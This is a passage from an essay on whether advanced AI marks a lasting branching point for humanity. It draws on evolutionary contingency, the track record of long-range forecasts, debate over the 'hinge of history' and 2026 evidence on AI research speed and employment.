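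Biologists can test such claims by rerunning a small piece of history. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and froze samples as they evolved. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells. After more than 30,000 generations, only one had gained the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Lenski and his colleagues then revived its frozen ancestors and let them evolve again. Some bacteria from after about generation 20,000 gained the ability again, but none from before then did, so an earlier mutation had apparently made it possible.

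Writing in 2006 about replaying evolution, the philosopher John Beatty distinguished two meanings of contingency that this experiment helps to illustrate. An outcome may be contingent because the same starting point can lead to different results, as when only one of twelve populations evolved the ability to use citrate. It may also be contingent on an earlier event, as this ability depended on an earlier mutation. A branching point needs contingency in both senses, since it has to pass the tests of alternatives and persistence.

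Applied to AI, this suggests that anyone who calls "the singularity" contingent or inevitable has to specify which feature of it they mean. Many companies in several countries are trying to build machines that outperform people at intellectual work, so there may be many paths to such a machine, and removing one company would probably change only the date it arrives. The first such machine's goals, or who owns it, could depend on a much smaller event. Even then, that event might not matter a thousand years later, because competition might lead to the same result from every starting point, as Hanson suspects.

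### Who humanity is

A branching point for the species has to be one for everyone, but large changes rarely affect everyone equally. In the dispute over the Anthropocene, many scholars objected to blaming "humanity" for a warming climate. Simon quotes Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, who trace the warming to processes that were highly unequal from the start, and he reports proposals to rename the epoch after capitalism or technology. Similar objections apply to talk of humanity's choice about AI, since most people have no part in that choice.

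People also disagree about which changes are catastrophes. Al-Amoudi recalls that conservative commentators described the abolition of slavery as one. He recommends asking which groups suffer most from a catastrophe and which bear the burden of preventing it.

Simon thinks that demands for justice and urgent prevention are incompatible, because justice concerns a long unequal process in the past and prevention concerns a sudden break in the future. The treaty on the ozone layer suggests that both demands can be met together. Governments acted quickly to prevent a future danger, and from 1991 richer countries, which had produced most of the harmful chemicals, paid into a fund that helped poorer countries replace them.

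A change can pass the test of scope even if it affects people unequally. If one per cent of people ruled permanently over the rest, rulers and subjects would have opposite fortunes, but they would all live under the same arrangement and nobody could leave it. A change fails the test when some societies can continue on their own course. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, refuse contact with outsiders and have lived through the arrival of the internet without using it, but they couldn't have kept out the smoke of a nuclear war.

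The scope of a change therefore depends on whether anyone can stay outside it, not on who is responsible for it. A handful of people could set the course of the whole species without the species having chosen it. The phrase "humanity at a crossroads" would then describe accurately who bears the consequences, but it would be very misleading about who makes the decision.

The test becomes harder to apply if some people stop being human. Suppose a tenth of the population altered their minds and bodies so much that they became a different species, while the rest stayed the same. Humanity would have divided, but most of it would have continued as before. But if the altered tenth came to control the food supply and the armies, the others would share the consequences of a change they had declined to make.

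## What forecasting records and present signs can tell us

Popper thought that nobody could predict history where it depends on future discoveries. Some parts of politics, such as national borders, change more slowly than science. Researchers can measure how far ahead people foresee those changes by collecting forecasts and checking them later, but few have waited decades to do so.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

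Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Each person gave the probability that an event would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups forecast whether each of 21 countries, such as Pakistan, Brazil and Sweden, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

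They measured accuracy with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Giving 90 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.01, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
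| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists did well even when forecasting 25 years ahead, although they spent only about a minute on each country. On average they gave a probability of 72 per cent to the declarations that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for the other forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions may have been enough to make these forecasts, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and whether it felt its existence was under threat. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters, perhaps because their field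 has fewer reliable principles.

This is evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead. But only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in that time, so the specialists' success rests on very few events. A singularity would also be nearly the opposite of a slow-moving variable.

Many older long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a single test link would count. A 1980 forecast is easier to check because it gave a number for world population in 2000. The forecast was 6.35 billion, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. It was based on the assumption that nothing very surprising would happen, and it was much more accurate than von Foerster's curve, with its date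 of November 2026.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

Early forecasts about AI were mostly too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' predictions looked much like non-experts'.

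Surveys of AI researchers have a different weakness, which is that the answers change with the wording of the question and from one survey to the next. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2018). The typical answer was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within about 45 years. When the question was about machines being able to do every job, the typical answer was about 120 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and between those two surveys the date for the first question moved from 2060 to 2047.

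Since about 2020, forecasters have usually underestimated AI's progress on tests. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that professional forecasters expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The best model scored 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records on other questions put the probability at 2.3 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

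Forecasters can underestimate how well AI will do on examinations, but people who extrapolate from tests may be overestimating what it can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares popular forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The forecasts extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Inside the companies, AI completed much shorter tasks than the trend implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly than the trend between June and October, though four months is a short period.

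### Events that happen once or never

Good forecasters earn their reputations on many questions, but a singularity would happen at most once. The closest comparison in the study by Tetlock and colleagues is nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11 per cent chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse on this question, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better), however good their other forecasts were.

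Even the peaceful result doesn't show who was right. If the true risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years would still have been 28 per cent. Someone who initially thought a yearly risk of 5 per cent and a risk of almost nothing were equally likely should now, after 25 years of evidence, be only about 78 per cent confident of the lower figure.

The scoring method also matters more for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent. If it happens, their Brier scores are close, at 0.81 and 0.998. The logarithmic score, −ln(f), where f is the probability given to what happened, is 2.3 for the first and 6.9 for the second, so it penalises the second forecaster far more. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for this purpose. In their own study, forecasters could answer only in steps of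 ten percentage points, so they had to record a 1 per cent risk as zero.

A forum post, *the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, argues that the long-range forecasts in one tournament read more like opinion polls than predictions. This seems too harsh for 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, but fair for longer periods and stranger events. In 1997, specialists gave a 40 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century and other forecasters gave 42 per cent, so knowing which group had been more accurate wouldn't help anyone choose between their views.

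### Starting from a prior

Without a track record, one can start from a prior, the probability a claim deserves before anyone looks at the evidence. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues this way against the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later.

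Suppose a hundred trillion people are still to come, and nothing marks anyone out in advance. The chance that a particular person is among the million most influential is then one in 100 million. Evidence can raise this figure, and the rule for doing so is

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 raises the odds to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9 per cent. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, the same evidence raises the probability only to about 1 in a million, and reaching 10 per cent would take a Bayes factor of more than 10 million. MacAskill points out that a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that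 the case for a uniquely important present consists mostly of informal arguments.

People can also wrongly conclude that they live at a turning point in history. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the pack is more likely to be unshuffled than to have landed that way by chance. Similarly, MacAskill thinks that people who conclude they are at the centre of history should suspect their own reasoning. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si told the king of Qin that his chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king did unify China, but his dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, although the idea of a single Chinese empire lasted for two millennia. Li Si was therefore wrong about the dynasty's security, but he had a much better case that unification was important.

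Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's claim assumes humanity will survive. People who call this a decisive time mostly do so because they fear that humanity may soon die out, in which case there won't be a hundred trillion more people. A prior has to average over both survival and extinction, and the average depends heavily on the small populations. Suppose a group is equally likely to have 10 members or 1,000. Its expected size is 505, and 1/505 is about 0.2 per cent. But a member's chance of being the most influential is ½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/1,000, or about 5 per cent.

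In Mogensen's main example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then at least 1 in 77,000. Raising that probability to 10 per cent would require a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is still demanding, instead of more than 10 million. The requirement almost disappears if the claim concerns generations instead of individuals, because a 10 per cent chance that this generation is the last means at least a 10 per cent chance that no later one will have more influence. But that would be true of a last generation even if it could do nothing to save itself.

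MacAskill also argues from experience. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most threats to humanity and accepted slavery, so that person's money would probably do more good if we had it. If knowledge keeps improving, people in 2400 should be able to use our money better than we can. Mogensen objects that this argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. If a reformer in 1600 persuaded people to oppose torture and their descendants built better institutions, the reformer may have had enormous influence, but MacAskill's definition would credit part of it to the descendants.

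MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual in two respects. First, everyone still lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach them all, and a given amount of resources is a larger share of the total than it would be if civilisation spanned many stars. Second, growth is exceptionally fast, which he considers the stronger argument. Growth of even 2 per cent a year can't last 10,000 years, because the economy would then have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Periods of fast growth must therefore be brief, and people may make the most dangerous inventions during them. These are good reasons to expect an influential period within the next few thousand years, but not specifically in the 2020s.

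MacAskill's measure also differs from the idea of a branching point because it depends on what people know. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future without any way of knowing it, and calls such a time "pivotal" but not influential. A branching point only has to be pivotal, so the argument about who can use their money best only partly applies to it. The low prior still counts strongly against the claim that one particular decade decides everything, but much less against the claim that this is one of many periods in which something lasting could be settled. The second claim also fits better with his later estimate that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value.

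### The forecasts of 2026

Sam Altman's remark in July 2026 that humanity was now in the singularity is hard to score because no later event would clearly refute it. Others have made more exact forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

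Paul Christiano expects even faster change. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

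In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that advanced AI will transform society, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace. For example, if a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery still leaves eight years of testing. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan accepted that self-improving AI systems might one day break this pattern, but doubted that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

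| Who | Forecast | Does it involve more than one outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | The singularity has begun and will be hugely positive | No |
| Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Yes: even odds of disaster if companies press ahead, so he wants a pause |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | No |
| Erdil | 20 per cent chance of an explosion before 2029, and full automation around 2040 | No |
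| Kapoor and colleagues | Large changes, at a pace that institutions set | Partly: they think reform and resilience would reduce the harm |

Most of these forecasts are about dates. Christiano's is the clearest exception, because he thinks people could still choose a safer course. But a pause would need several companies, and probably several governments, to act together. So his view supports the test of alternatives, but it doesn't show that a small cause could decide the outcome.

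The next year may not do much to settle the argument over dates either. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving by November 2027 and another gives it one in ten. If it doesn't arrive, someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should favour the second by only about 57 per cent to 43. Its arrival would favour the first forecaster much more strongly, though by then it may matter less who was right.

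Patel argues mainly from progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in the subject. Toby Ord replied that AI still shows little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel answered that AI companies don't need it to, because they want methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, and they can test a method without a deep theory of why it works.

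In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson doubts that skill in mathematics and programming will carry over so easily to other work. He argues that training a nation's best students in mathematics may prepare them for other jobs, but that no country could get rich by selling mathematical advice. He adds that AI has made little progress in most other jobs. Patel's case is stronger for AI research, where computers can check many of the results, than for every field by 2030.

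### Measurements of speed

Several measurements suggest that AI research is already speeding up. Patel cites the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of this research in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Hanson is cautious about the acceleration, and reports that some people read the doubling as a one-time jump or as a result of shifting computing power towards one kind of training.

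Use of AI inside the companies has risen sharply too. According to Patel, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. These sums don't measure how much useful research this use produced. METR's figure covers only well-defined tasks, so neither measure shows how AI would do on the messier work in Naam's comparison.

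Hanson would expect the total wages paid to programmers to rise if AI made them much more productive, but he reports no noticeable rise.

### Effects on employment

Researchers have looked for effects of AI outside the laboratories in employment data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it finds no clear fall in total employment.

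These results may be consistent, since a firm can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had greatly reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain part of the decline. So far, the effects on employment look real in some places but far smaller than the changes inside AI companies.

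### What would show that the future is open

All these figures measure how fast AI is improving or how far its effects have spread. They don't show whether civilisation is at a branching point, where the goals of the first advanced AI system would shape everything that follows. Scores, research speeds and employment figures could be the same even if every advanced system would end up behaving in much the same way, whoever built it, and societies would adapt to it in much the same way.

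Researchers could look for the difference more directly by training several small models that differ only slightly, using each to help train its successor, and repeating this for many generations, much as Lenski did with his bacteria. If the model families' goals grew steadily further apart, that would be evidence of alternatives and of sensitivity to small causes. If they kept converging, it would suggest that early details wash out. Small models might not behave like the largest ones, so the results might not apply to them.

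The gap between competitors also matters. Hanson notes that one AI far better than all others at military and security programming could upset the balance of power, but that the danger is much smaller if many firms sell similar systems. If rivals stopped catching up and the leader's advantage grew with each new model, a small early lead would be much more likely to have lasting effects.

Persistence is easiest to study where people try to reverse a decision. Some organisations that hand work to AI will later want to give it back to people, and researchers could record how long this takes and what it costs. A hospital might be able to rehire staff within months, for example, or it might find no trained staff left to hire. If reversals became harder every year across many countries, the changes would be developing the hysteresis that a lasting branch requires.

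Countries that choose different AI rules could provide evidence about how far the effects of one country's choices reach. If these countries used equally capable AI for a decade and still worked and governed themselves very differently, several futures would be possible with AI, but no single choice would have settled the future of the species. If the cautious countries all had to copy the leader within a few years, the leader's early choices would matter to everyone.
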